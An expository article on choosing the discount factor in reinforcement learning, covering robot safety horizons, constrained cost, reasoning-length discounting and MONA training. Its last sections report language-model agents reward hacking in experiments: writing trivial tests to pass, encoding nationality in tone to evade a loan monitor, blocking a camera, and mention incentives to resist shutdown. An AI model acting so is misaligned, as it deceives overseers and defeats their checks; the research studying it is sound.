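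Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran a sweep that avoids this ambiguity. Their agents had nothing to learn because they knew the rules of each task and chose actions by searching ahead. In each task, an agent can run unreliable tests, each with a penalty, before committing to an answer. One planner counts only rewards and penalties. The other also counts the information it expects to gain from each test, so it can choose a test even if the penalty is slightly larger than the reward the test adds.

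The diagnosis task has four possible conditions and two tests. In the inspection task, the agent has to find the one good option out of four. The table shows how often each planner gave the right answer in 500 episodes.

| γ | Effective horizon | Diagnosis, rewards only | Diagnosis, with information | Inspection, rewards only | Inspection, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 88.0% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
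| 0.95 | 20 steps | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90.2% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| 1 | no limit | 89.6% | 97.4% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the advantage of counting information from 1 to 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task, and from −3 to 22 in the inspection task. Only the differences at 0.99 are too large to be chance. Cooper and Velasquez describe performance as "robust" to γ in their main text, but that description fits only the easier third task, where both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time.

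They attribute the change to a low γ cutting the horizon below the number of tests an agent needs. But the horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps, and the information-counting planner made only about five inspections per episode at γ = 0.99. More likely, γ crossed a switching value. At γ = 0.95, this planner stopped after about two inspections, with a 60% chance of being right. The reward is 10 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its expected reward was 6.4. Delaying that reward by one step lowers its value by 0.32 at γ = 0.95 and by 0.06 at γ = 0.99. The penalty for an inspection is only 0.5, so this difference could easily decide whether another inspection is worthwhile.

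The sweep jumps from a horizon of 20 steps to one of 100, so it doesn't show where the change happens. Testing horizons of 30, 45 and 70 steps would narrow it down. Whether the change matters also depends on the evaluation criterion. In the diagnosis task at γ = 0.99, the two planners earned almost the same average reward, −1.56 with information and −1.65 without, because the additional tests reduced the reward by nearly as much as they increased it.

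### Testing for failed learning

Scoring a trained agent's policy at its training discount factor, γ, can reveal a learning failure. If another policy scores higher at that γ, the agent hasn't learned the optimal policy for it. If no known policy scores higher but the agent still does badly on the evaluation criterion, the training γ is probably unsuitable.

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) report the numbers needed for this test in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*. They trained a simulated robot on three tasks that lasted up to 2,000 steps. In the first, the robot had to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. The second also gave each zone its own deadline, and missing a deadline ended the episode. In the third, each visit changed a zone's colour, and the robot had to make six zones the same colour.

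Li and colleagues trained PPO with γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 and compared the agents by their undiscounted scores. Lower discount factors did better in all three tasks, most clearly in the timed one. The optimal policy for γ = 1 maximizes the undiscounted score by definition, so the PPO agents trained with γ = 1 must have failed to learn it.

The researchers suspected that the returns varied too much for PPO to estimate values reliably. They changed the algorithm so that its value network also predicted how much the return would vary, and made smaller updates where the predicted variation was large. They also built a hierarchical agent, in which an upper policy with γ = 1 chose the next zone and a lower policy steered the robot there. The table shows average scores in two of the tasks at both discount factors.

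| Agent | Timed task, scored at 0.99 | Timed task, scored at 1 | Colour task, scored at 0.99 | Colour task, scored at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 | 0.60 | 16.45 |
| PPO with predicted variation, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 | 0.32 | 16.33 |
| Hierarchical agent, γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 | 0.93 | 18.95 |

In the timed task, the ordinary PPO agent had the best score at γ = 0.99 and the worst at γ = 1, which suggests that it had learned the wrong objective fairly well. Its behaviour on one difficult map fits this. Two zones were about to reach their deadlines, but the agent always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its runs soon failed. The modified agent with γ = 1 went straight to the two urgent zones.

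In the colour task, the hierarchical agent outscored ordinary PPO even when returns were discounted at γ = 0.99, by 0.93 to 0.60. PPO therefore did poorly on the very objective it was trained to maximise, so changing γ alone might not have helped. A sweep that reported only undiscounted scores would have shown PPO behind in both tasks, but not that the causes differed.

### One task, three different sweeps

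Sweeps of the discount factor on the same task can look very different depending on the algorithm and the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, the agent adjusted a genetic algorithm that searched for a hidden string of 300 bits by altering and recombining candidate solutions. The table shows the expected number of candidates the genetic algorithm needed to evaluate, divided by the length of the string, for the best policy found in training. Lower numbers are better.

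| γ | DDQN, plain reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

The best possible policy needs 5.75 evaluations per bit. With the plain reward, DDQN came close to this only at the two highest discount factors. The study attributes this to the length of the search. Even for strings of 100 bits, a good policy takes about 150 steps, and most of them come late in the search, when the settings need to change fastest. At γ = 0.99, a reward 150 steps away has only 22% of its full weight.

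But with the shifted reward, the best result came at γ = 0.99. A horizon of 100 steps was therefore long enough to produce a good policy, so the agent trained on the plain reward may have done poorly because it failed to learn. The shifted reward subtracts a constant at every step, which encourages exploration because actions the agent hasn't tried keep their higher estimates. But it also penalizes long searches and may have changed which policy was optimal. Scoring both policies by the plain reward at γ = 0.99 would help separate these explanations. If the policy learned with the shifted reward scored higher, the agent trained on the plain reward had failed to learn.

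PPO's results hardly changed with γ, but it was stuck on poor policies at every value. The variance of its returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew rapidly with the length of the search at γ = 1. The study also tried Li and colleagues' modified PPO, without success. A flat sweep is evidence that a decision doesn't depend on γ only if the agent learned a good policy for at least one of the values tested.

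## A walking robot and harm that arrives after the horizon

A walking robot that misplaces a foot may stay upright for another half second before it falls. If the agent gives too little weight to the fall, it keeps making the mistake. The designer can raise γ above the switching value, or keep γ the same and lower the switching value by increasing the penalty for falling, though a larger penalty doesn't always work.

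### A penalty 50 steps away

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 now and causes a failure 50 steps later. The agent avoids the action only if the discounted penalty is larger than the gain, so the penalty has to exceed 1/γ⁵⁰. The table shows the minimum penalty for three delays.

| γ | Failure after 10 steps | Failure after 50 steps | Failure after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 194 | 38,000 |
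| 0.95 | 1.7 | 13 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

A designer who keeps γ = 0.95 and sets the penalty at 13 gets the right behaviour only for failures about 50 steps away. The same penalty makes the agent give up gains of almost 8 to avoid a failure 10 steps away, but less than 0.08 to avoid one 100 steps away.

A larger penalty for falling may not make the agent choose the safer route if falls on that route happen sooner. Suppose a careful route has a 5% chance of a fall at the next step, and a fast route has a 50% chance of a fall after 50 steps. At γ = 0.95, the discounted risk is 0.048 on the careful route and 0.038 on the fast one. The agent prefers the fast route despite ten times the risk of a fall, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference. The careful route has the lower discounted risk only if γ is above about 0.954.

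### When failure is already certain

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states irrecoverable and work out how large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of them.

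They assume that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps, and that the agent then pays a penalty C at every step forever. At best, the dangerous path earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the penalties start. At worst, the safe path earns the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe path is still better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A penalty of C at every step from failure onward has a discounted total of C/(1−γ) at the moment of failure. The table gives the required penalty as this total, applied once at failure, for rewards between 0 and 1.

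| γ | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 1,930 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 240 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 65 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 51 |

These penalties are larger than those in the first table because each must outweigh up to 50 steps of gains instead of one. When γ is very close to 1, the required penalty is about H, the most the agent could have gained before failing. When γ is lower, the penalty must be larger to make up for discounting.

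Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and a learned model that looked ten steps ahead. Their agents earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, with far fewer safety violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning, a trade-off that *ROSARL* (2023) also describes. Looking further ahead would reveal earlier mistakes, but errors in the learned model build up with every predicted step.

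The proof applies only if each action has one certain result. The researchers outline an extension to random outcomes, but it has the same difficulty as the two routes. An action counts as dangerous when its risk reaches p, and q is the smallest chance that a dangerous action causes a failure within H steps. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, so no γ meets this condition.

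### Limits on discounted cost

A designer can avoid choosing a penalty by having the agent maximize its reward subject to a limit on expected cost, where each violation adds 1 to the cost. Algorithms often discount this cost as they do the reward. A policy can then satisfy the limit and still violate the safety rule most of the time.

Suppose the limit is 0.1, which seems strict, and a policy behaves safely for n steps and then violates the rule at every step forever. Its discounted cost is γ^n/(1−γ).

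| γ | Safe steps needed to meet the limit | Violations in the first 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 956 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 896 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 312 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 0 |

Lowering the limit helps little. At γ = 0.95, reducing it to 0.01 adds only 45 safe steps. *ROSARL* attributes the violations that remain frequent in practice to generous limits, but when γ is low, even a strict limit does not prevent late violations.

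Applying the limit from every state the robot reaches, not just the start, rules out this policy, because the violations eventually come close enough to count. The warning may still come too late, though. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the four rival methods used a separate discount factor for safety. For a one-legged hopping robot, tuning set this factor to 0.6 and the risk limit to 0.3. If the limit applies to the discounted chance of a fall, a certain fall three steps away counts as 0.6³, or 0.22, which is below the limit. The robot gets a warning only two steps before it falls, which is not enough if it needs five to recover. The tuning didn't try any safety discount factor above 0.7.

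An undiscounted limit on the chance of failure over a fixed period counts late failures as much as early ones. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou proposed a limit like this for infrastructure.

### The worst moment ahead

A sum of costs is a poor measure of safety in any case, because many harmless steps don't make up for one fall. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, instead judge a state by the worst moment that follows it. Suppose a danger signal is −1 while the robot is upright and 1 when it has fallen. The value of a state is then the highest signal from now on, and a positive value means that a fall is coming:

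value of a state = the larger of the danger now and the value of the next state

Learning from this equation is difficult because it can leave errors in place. Suppose a robot stands still in a safe position, but the agent's estimate for that position is 5. The larger of −1 and 5 is 5, so the estimate never changes. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a discount factor:

value = (1−γ) × danger now + γ × (the larger of the danger now and the value of the next state)

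Each update now multiplies the error by γ, so the estimate approaches −1. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact solutions and used the method on simulated systems with up to 18 variables.

However, discounting can again hide harm that arrives late. If a fall is n steps away, the value is 2γ^n − 1. A positive value warns the agent, but the value is positive only when γ^n is above one half. The warning therefore comes no earlier than the half-life of γ allows, which is 13 steps before the fall at γ = 0.95 and 68 at γ = 0.99. Any earlier state looks safe, even if it is already irrecoverable. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces this error, because the discounted value approaches the original one.

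*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a limited number of steps, so it doesn't need a discount factor. Its optional discounting multiplies each future danger signal by γ to the power of its delay, then takes the worst result. With γ = 0.95 and a fall 50 steps away, the value is 0.08, compared with −0.85 under Fisac and colleagues' equation. The sign is correct, but the warning is faint enough that a small estimation error could hide it.

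Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, compared Fisac and colleagues' method, in which γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99, with one that takes the worst signal over a random number of steps. They trained both in simulation for a humanoid robot, then applied them to recordings of people pushing a real one or throwing balls at it. The table shows how early the first warning came, as a share of the time before the failure.

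| Method | Balance, simulated | Balance, real robot | Thrown balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 steps | 100% | 81% | 74% |
| Average of 20 steps | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Average of 2 steps | 57% | 84% | 49% |
| One step | 26% | 74% | 41% |
| One step, discounted | 22% | 62% | 14% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row mainly to learning one step at a time, which spreads information about a fall to earlier steps very slowly. In simulation, their own method did nearly as badly when it used one step (fourth row), which supports this explanation. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether γ = 0.99 is high enough.

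On the real robot, the short average of two steps worked best for balance, but the differences between the first three rows are small compared with the variation between trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors made long predictions unreliable, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls, which moved smoothly. A long horizon helps more when the events that cause the harm are predictable.

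### How far ahead a walking robot should look

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tested the safety horizon on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained a safety critic, a set of neural networks that predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. When an action would lower the predicted safety too much, a filter changes the action only as much as needed to prevent that. The robot learned to walk using PPO with the filter on.

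The researchers compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, training five robots for each. Each robot chose 50 actions per second, so these horizons ranged from a fiftieth of a second to one second. They trained the robots on flat ground, then tested them on flat and uneven ground with one of two disturbances. The first added large random errors to the robot's actions, and the second pushed the robot twice as hard as in training. The researchers also varied how often each disturbance occurred.

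Every horizon did better than walking without a filter. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. With a horizon of 1, the robot fell more often under strong disturbances because the critic detected the danger too late. With a horizon of 50, the filter intervened too often, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. Ju and colleagues present these results only as graphs, which show how the horizons rank more clearly than how much they differ. Their list of settings also gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which horizon their other experiments used.

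Their explanation is that longer predictions are harder to learn and become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a push that knocks the robot over, whatever its position. The chance of a fall is then 22% within 25 steps and 39% within 50. A critic with the longer horizon is therefore trained on many more healthy positions labelled unsafe because of pushes it couldn't have predicted.

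Ju and colleagues also multiplied the weight of each unsafe example by 0.95 for every step between it and the fall. An example 25 steps before a fall had 28% of its full weight, and one 50 steps before had 8%. The 50-step critic was still too cautious, even though the examples furthest from a fall had relatively little effect on its training.

SafeFall, another fall predictor, learns to recognize only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. On flat ground, it gave a warning 12 steps before a fall on average, compared with 30 for Ju and colleagues' critic. SafeFall also classified 17% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 8% for the critic. But the critic raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2% for SafeFall.

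H is a fixed window rather than a discount factor, so with H = 25 a fall counts fully if it is within 25 steps and not at all if it is later. A γ of 0.96 also has an effective horizon of 25 steps, but it gives a fall at that distance only 36% of full weight. The experiment therefore supports a safety horizon of about half a second for this robot, but doesn't show that γ = 0.96 would work equally well.

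### One horizon for the task, another for safety

A robot may need a minute to cross a room but only half a second to fall over. At 50 actions per second, a one-minute horizon requires γ ≈ 0.9997, while the best safety horizon in Ju and colleagues' experiment was 25 steps (half a second). Using the short horizon for both the task and safety would leave the robot with little reason to cross the room, and the long one would make falls very hard to predict. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) also uses a separate discount factor for safety.

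Separate horizons are less likely to cause the repeated building and undoing seen with the network zones, because the safety filter overrides the task policy instead of alternating with it. But the task policy may keep producing actions that the filter has to change. Ju and colleagues reduced this conflict by penalising the policy during training for the difference between its action and the filtered one.

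The safety horizon must cover the time between the last moment the robot can prevent a harm and the harm itself. For a stumble, that may be half a second. But if the robot is ten minutes' walk from its charger, a filter that looks half a second ahead will detect that the battery is running out about ten minutes too late. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the horizon to common times to failure, but a rare failure that develops slowly needs a longer one. The designer could add a second safety critic that makes one prediction a minute, or include the battery in the task reward, which already has a long horizon.

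This case gives limited support to the idea that safety decisions need a shorter horizon. The short horizon worked because the robot's falls developed quickly and longer predictions were unreliable, and neither reason applies to every kind of harm.

### Impatience and indifference to risk

An agent with a low γ can appear to ignore risk when it is only discounting a harm that arrives late. Suppose an action earns 1 now and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50 after 50 steps. The expected loss is 5, which is discounted to 0.38 at γ = 0.95 and to 3.0 at γ = 0.99. Only the agent with γ = 0.95 takes the action, because its discounted loss is smaller than the immediate reward.

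Both agents have the same attitude to risk, since each judges a gamble by its average outcome. If the loss came immediately, both would refuse. The designer can check for impatience by replacing the gamble with a certain loss of 5 after 50 steps. The agent with γ = 0.95 still accepts, so uncertainty can't be why it accepts.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, treat the two preferences as separate settings. The discount function determines how much delay matters, and a risk measure determines how much uncertainty matters. One of their measures, entropic risk, replaces an uncertain return G with the certain amount

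−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

where E is the average over outcomes and a higher β means more aversion to risk.

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid chooses one of six rewards, and the more distant ones take longer to reach. Most rewards are gambles with two equally likely results. The table shows the best choice for each of three attitudes to risk, with ordinary discounting and with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t).

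| Attitude to risk | Best choice at γ = 0.8 | Best choice with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 3 steps | 40 or 0, after 1 step |
| Averse (β = 0.5) | 40 or 10, after 5 steps | 70 or 20, after 9 steps |
| More averse (β = 1.5) | 20 for certain, after 7 steps | 40 or 30, after 11 steps |

All six choices are different. Switching from γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting makes the neutral agent choose an earlier reward and both cautious agents choose a later one, so the effect depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Hyperbolic discounting discounts the first few steps more heavily and later steps less, which makes the distant, safer rewards more attractive to a cautious agent.

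γ and β are separate settings, but a low γ can still weaken an agent's aversion to risk. Suppose an agent with β = 1 faces equal chances of losing nothing or losing 2. If the loss is immediate, an agent using entropic risk treats the gamble as a certain loss of 1.43, 43% more than the average loss of 1. At γ = 0.95 and a delay of 50 steps, the possible loss shrinks to 0.154, and the agent treats the gamble as only 4% worse than its average. Discounting reduces the average loss in proportion to γ⁵⁰, but the amount the agent adds for risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of γ⁵⁰. Moghimi and colleagues prove more generally that, with smooth risk measures such as this one, an agent's choices between sufficiently distant outcomes approach those of a risk-neutral agent.

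Making a short-sighted agent more averse to risk is therefore a poor way to get it to avoid late harm. The designer would need to raise β from 1 to 13 for this agent to treat the delayed gamble as 43% worse than its average, and the agent would then be extremely cautious about immediate risks. Raising γ to 0.99 instead would make the agent treat the gamble as 29% worse than its average. That would restore most of the original caution at that delay and leave the agent's attitude to immediate risks unchanged.

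## Language-model agents and training for short horizons

A robot with a low γ may ignore a coming fall until it is too late to prevent it. For language-model agents, however, some researchers have proposed γ = 0 as a safety measure, because it gives an agent no incentive to prepare a trick that would earn reward only later. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to solve problems, write code and operate software.

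At the other extreme, the standard methods for training on human feedback haven't used discounting, which amounts to γ = 1, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes. The agent's horizon then depends on how long an episode can last.

### Tokens, actions and whole answers

If a designer does discount, the effect depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent fills in an online form in 20 actions, writes 200 tokens for each action and receives a single reward at the end.

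| One step is | Steps in the task | Weight of the final reward at the first step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A token | 4,000 | practically 0 |
| An action | 20 | 0.83 |
| The whole attempt | 1 | 1 |

A γ of 0.99 discounts the reward only mildly if each step is an action, but it shrinks the reward to almost nothing if each step is a token. A designer who counts tokens would need a γ of about 0.99995 to discount the task equally.

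Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In its simplest form, every token in an answer gets the same credit, so the whole answer is effectively one step.

Without discounting, the limit on an answer's length acts as the horizon. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes two models that were limited to about 16,000 tokens and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both wrote increasingly long reasoning until they reached the limit, and their training accuracy then fell because many answers ran past it. The share of overlong answers eventually levelled off, which suggests that the limit itself had begun to discourage long answers.

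In another experiment, a limit of about 8,000 tokens gave better results than 4,000 or 16,000 with the same number of training examples. The study's explanation is that a model needs more training to use a longer limit. Similarly, in the planning-loss result, the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time and computing power. They sometimes do this at great length even for a question like "What is 2+3?" In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) shortened the reasoning by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens.

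If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers take L steps on average, its value for γ near 1 is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy dominates. Ayoub and colleagues prove that above the Blackwell discount factor, the best policy gives the shortest correct answers of all the policies with the highest possible accuracy. A model can therefore write less, up to a point, without losing accuracy.

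The required γ can be very high. Suppose a model can use a quick method that is right 90% of the time and takes 200 tokens, or a careful one that is right 95% of the time and takes 500. The careful method is better only if 0.95γ⁵⁰⁰ exceeds 0.9γ²⁰⁰, which requires γ to be above about 0.99982. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about 5,500 tokens, eleven times the length of the careful answer. The horizon has to be this long because the 300 extra tokens raise accuracy by only five percentage points.

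Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. The table gives some of their results on mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to competition questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
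| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy in most of them. The apparently large gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, because that test has only 30 questions. The researchers tried several discount factors and kept the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. Their results show that a suitable γ exists for these problems, but a designer still has to search for it. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could make them less accurate.

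Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by half a point to one point. The model sometimes left out the formatting that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers to save tokens.

A designer could instead subtract a small penalty for every token. This is nearly equivalent to discounting when the penalty is small, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that larger penalties can trap the model in bad habits. If only the 500-token method works, a penalty of 0.002 per token makes it worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the model does better by giving up immediately. With γ = 0.998, the method is still worth 0.35. However, discounting gives the model no reason to cut short an attempt that will fail, because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

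### Credit for the early tokens

Ayoub and colleagues apply the factor γ^K to the whole answer, so the first and last tokens get the same credit. Discounting each token by its distance from the reward would give early tokens less. In a correct 500-token answer with γ = 0.99, the last token would get full credit and the first would get less than 1% of it.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* found that a lower γ for correctness made the model switch between approaches more often, abandon those that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and solve fewer problems, probably because early steps towards the solution got too little credit.

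A low γ worked well for a different signal, a penalty for repeating text. Only the tokens near a repetition contribute to it, so the model learns more precisely what to avoid when the penalty is concentrated there. The study modified PPO to give each reward its own discount factor, with a high γ for correctness and a low one for repetition. The discounted rewards still add up to one score per token, so this avoids the conflict between two policies that build and remove the same network zones.

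### How long to explore before acting

An agent that operates a phone or a computer can explore before committing to a course of action, for example by opening a menu and going back. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, trained language-model agents to decide when exploring is worthwhile. Each step is one action, such as a tap or a line of typed text. The agent keeps written notes on the screens it has seen.

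Their exploration reward compares how useful the agent's current notes are with how useful they would be after adding the next screen. They multiply the second quantity by γ² because the agent needs one step to see the new screen and another to use what it has learned. Exploring therefore increases this reward only if it multiplies the notes' estimated usefulness by more than 1/γ². The table gives 1/γ² and the average number of steps per task.

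| γ | Improvement needed | Household tasks in text | Online shopping | Android phone | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 times | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 times | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 times | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1 | any improvement | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 1 roughly doubled the number of steps in all four settings. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so even a tiny or mistaken estimate of improvement is enough to justify gathering more information. Hua and colleagues report that the agents then collected redundant information, which interfered with their decisions. The researchers chose γ = 0.9 for every setting.

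The step counts show clearly that γ controls how much these agents explore. Its effect on success is harder to judge, because the success rates for different values of γ appear only in graphs. γ also changes the size of the exploration reward through the factor γ², so part of its effect could come from rewarding exploration more rather than from a longer horizon, and the sweep doesn't separate the two. A γ of 0.9 has an effective horizon of only ten steps, yet agents trained with it typically took about twenty.

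### Why a short horizon might be safer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Some hacks take a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. Others need preparation, as when an agent might first block a sensor and later collect rewards that the sensor would have prevented. Blocking the sensor earns nothing by itself, so training encourages it only if later rewards count.

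Suppose preparing a hack lowers the current reward by 0.1 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The preparation is worthwhile at any γ above 0.1. If the hack raises the next reward by 100 instead, the preparation is worthwhile at any γ above 0.001. Lowering γ weakens the incentive to prepare a hack, but only γ = 0 removes it for hacks of every size. The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown or acquiring resources when the benefits come later.

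A fully myopic agent needs another source of foresight, such as a person who rates each action by how much they expect it to help later. This person doesn't have to be able to do the task. For example, someone who can't do a backflip could teach a robot to do one by rating its movements.

But the trainer then has to work out which early actions deserve credit for a later success, which reinforcement learning normally does automatically. The agent is also unlikely to learn a clever strategy if the trainer can't see its value. And the trainer becomes responsible for anticipating long-term harm.

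### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed this idea into MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method for language-model agents.

The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then makes the step more or less likely according to its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. This process repeats for each step, and later rewards never affect the training of earlier steps.

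ordinary training of a step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA: r₀ + approval of the step

In the Bellman equation, the overseer's approval replaces γ times the value of the next state. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns each part because the overseer approves of that part.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

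### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to elicit multi-step hacks. Both methods used the same rewards. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and had only two steps.

In the programming setting, the model first wrote tests for a task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thorough they were. For example, if the task was to check whether a triangle has two equal sides, the model could write ten correct tests that all have the answer "true", and a program that always returns "true" would pass them.

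Tests counted for a tenth as much as the program. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training gives a return of 0.7 for choosing thorough tests and 1.1 for choosing trivial ones, while MONA gives 0.1 for either choice.

The ordinary agents learned to write overly simple tests. They earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. In the example, however, MONA gives the model no reason to prefer thorough tests either. If the approval ignores thoroughness, how thorough the tests are probably depends on the model's habits from before this training.

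In the loan setting, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The ordinary agents learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary praised her low debt relative to her income. When an otherwise identical application listed her as English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. Changing the nationality made the ordinary agents' decisions much less accurate but didn't affect the MONA agents, which did about as well as is possible without that information.

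The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in both boxes. The researchers varied the horizon by changing how many upcoming rewards counted, and used approval in place of any later rewards.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, a very short horizon could leave the agent unable to do the task, but a somewhat longer one still produced the intended behaviour. In that case there are two switching values, one where the agent begins to do the task and another where it begins to cheat.

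Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried colluding but settled on competitive bids, as they did under MONA, so the auction couldn't show whether MONA helps. The researchers published the code for the grid experiment but not full details of how they trained the language models, so others can repeat the simplest experiment more exactly than the two that most resemble real use.

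### What MONA gives up

Agents trained with MONA usually earn less of the measured reward, because MONA doesn't train them to maximize the total. When that reward is a good measure of performance, they perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared the experts' view would have discouraged the move.

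The agent can still become more skilled than its overseer. If the approval equals the value that an expert would achieve from the next state, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because the agent can choose a better action at each step. If the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy.

A longer horizon can lower the total reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because an attractive second step leads to a large loss. The same kind of reversal occurs at the first fork. A designer therefore can't assume that each extra step of foresight raises both performance and risk.

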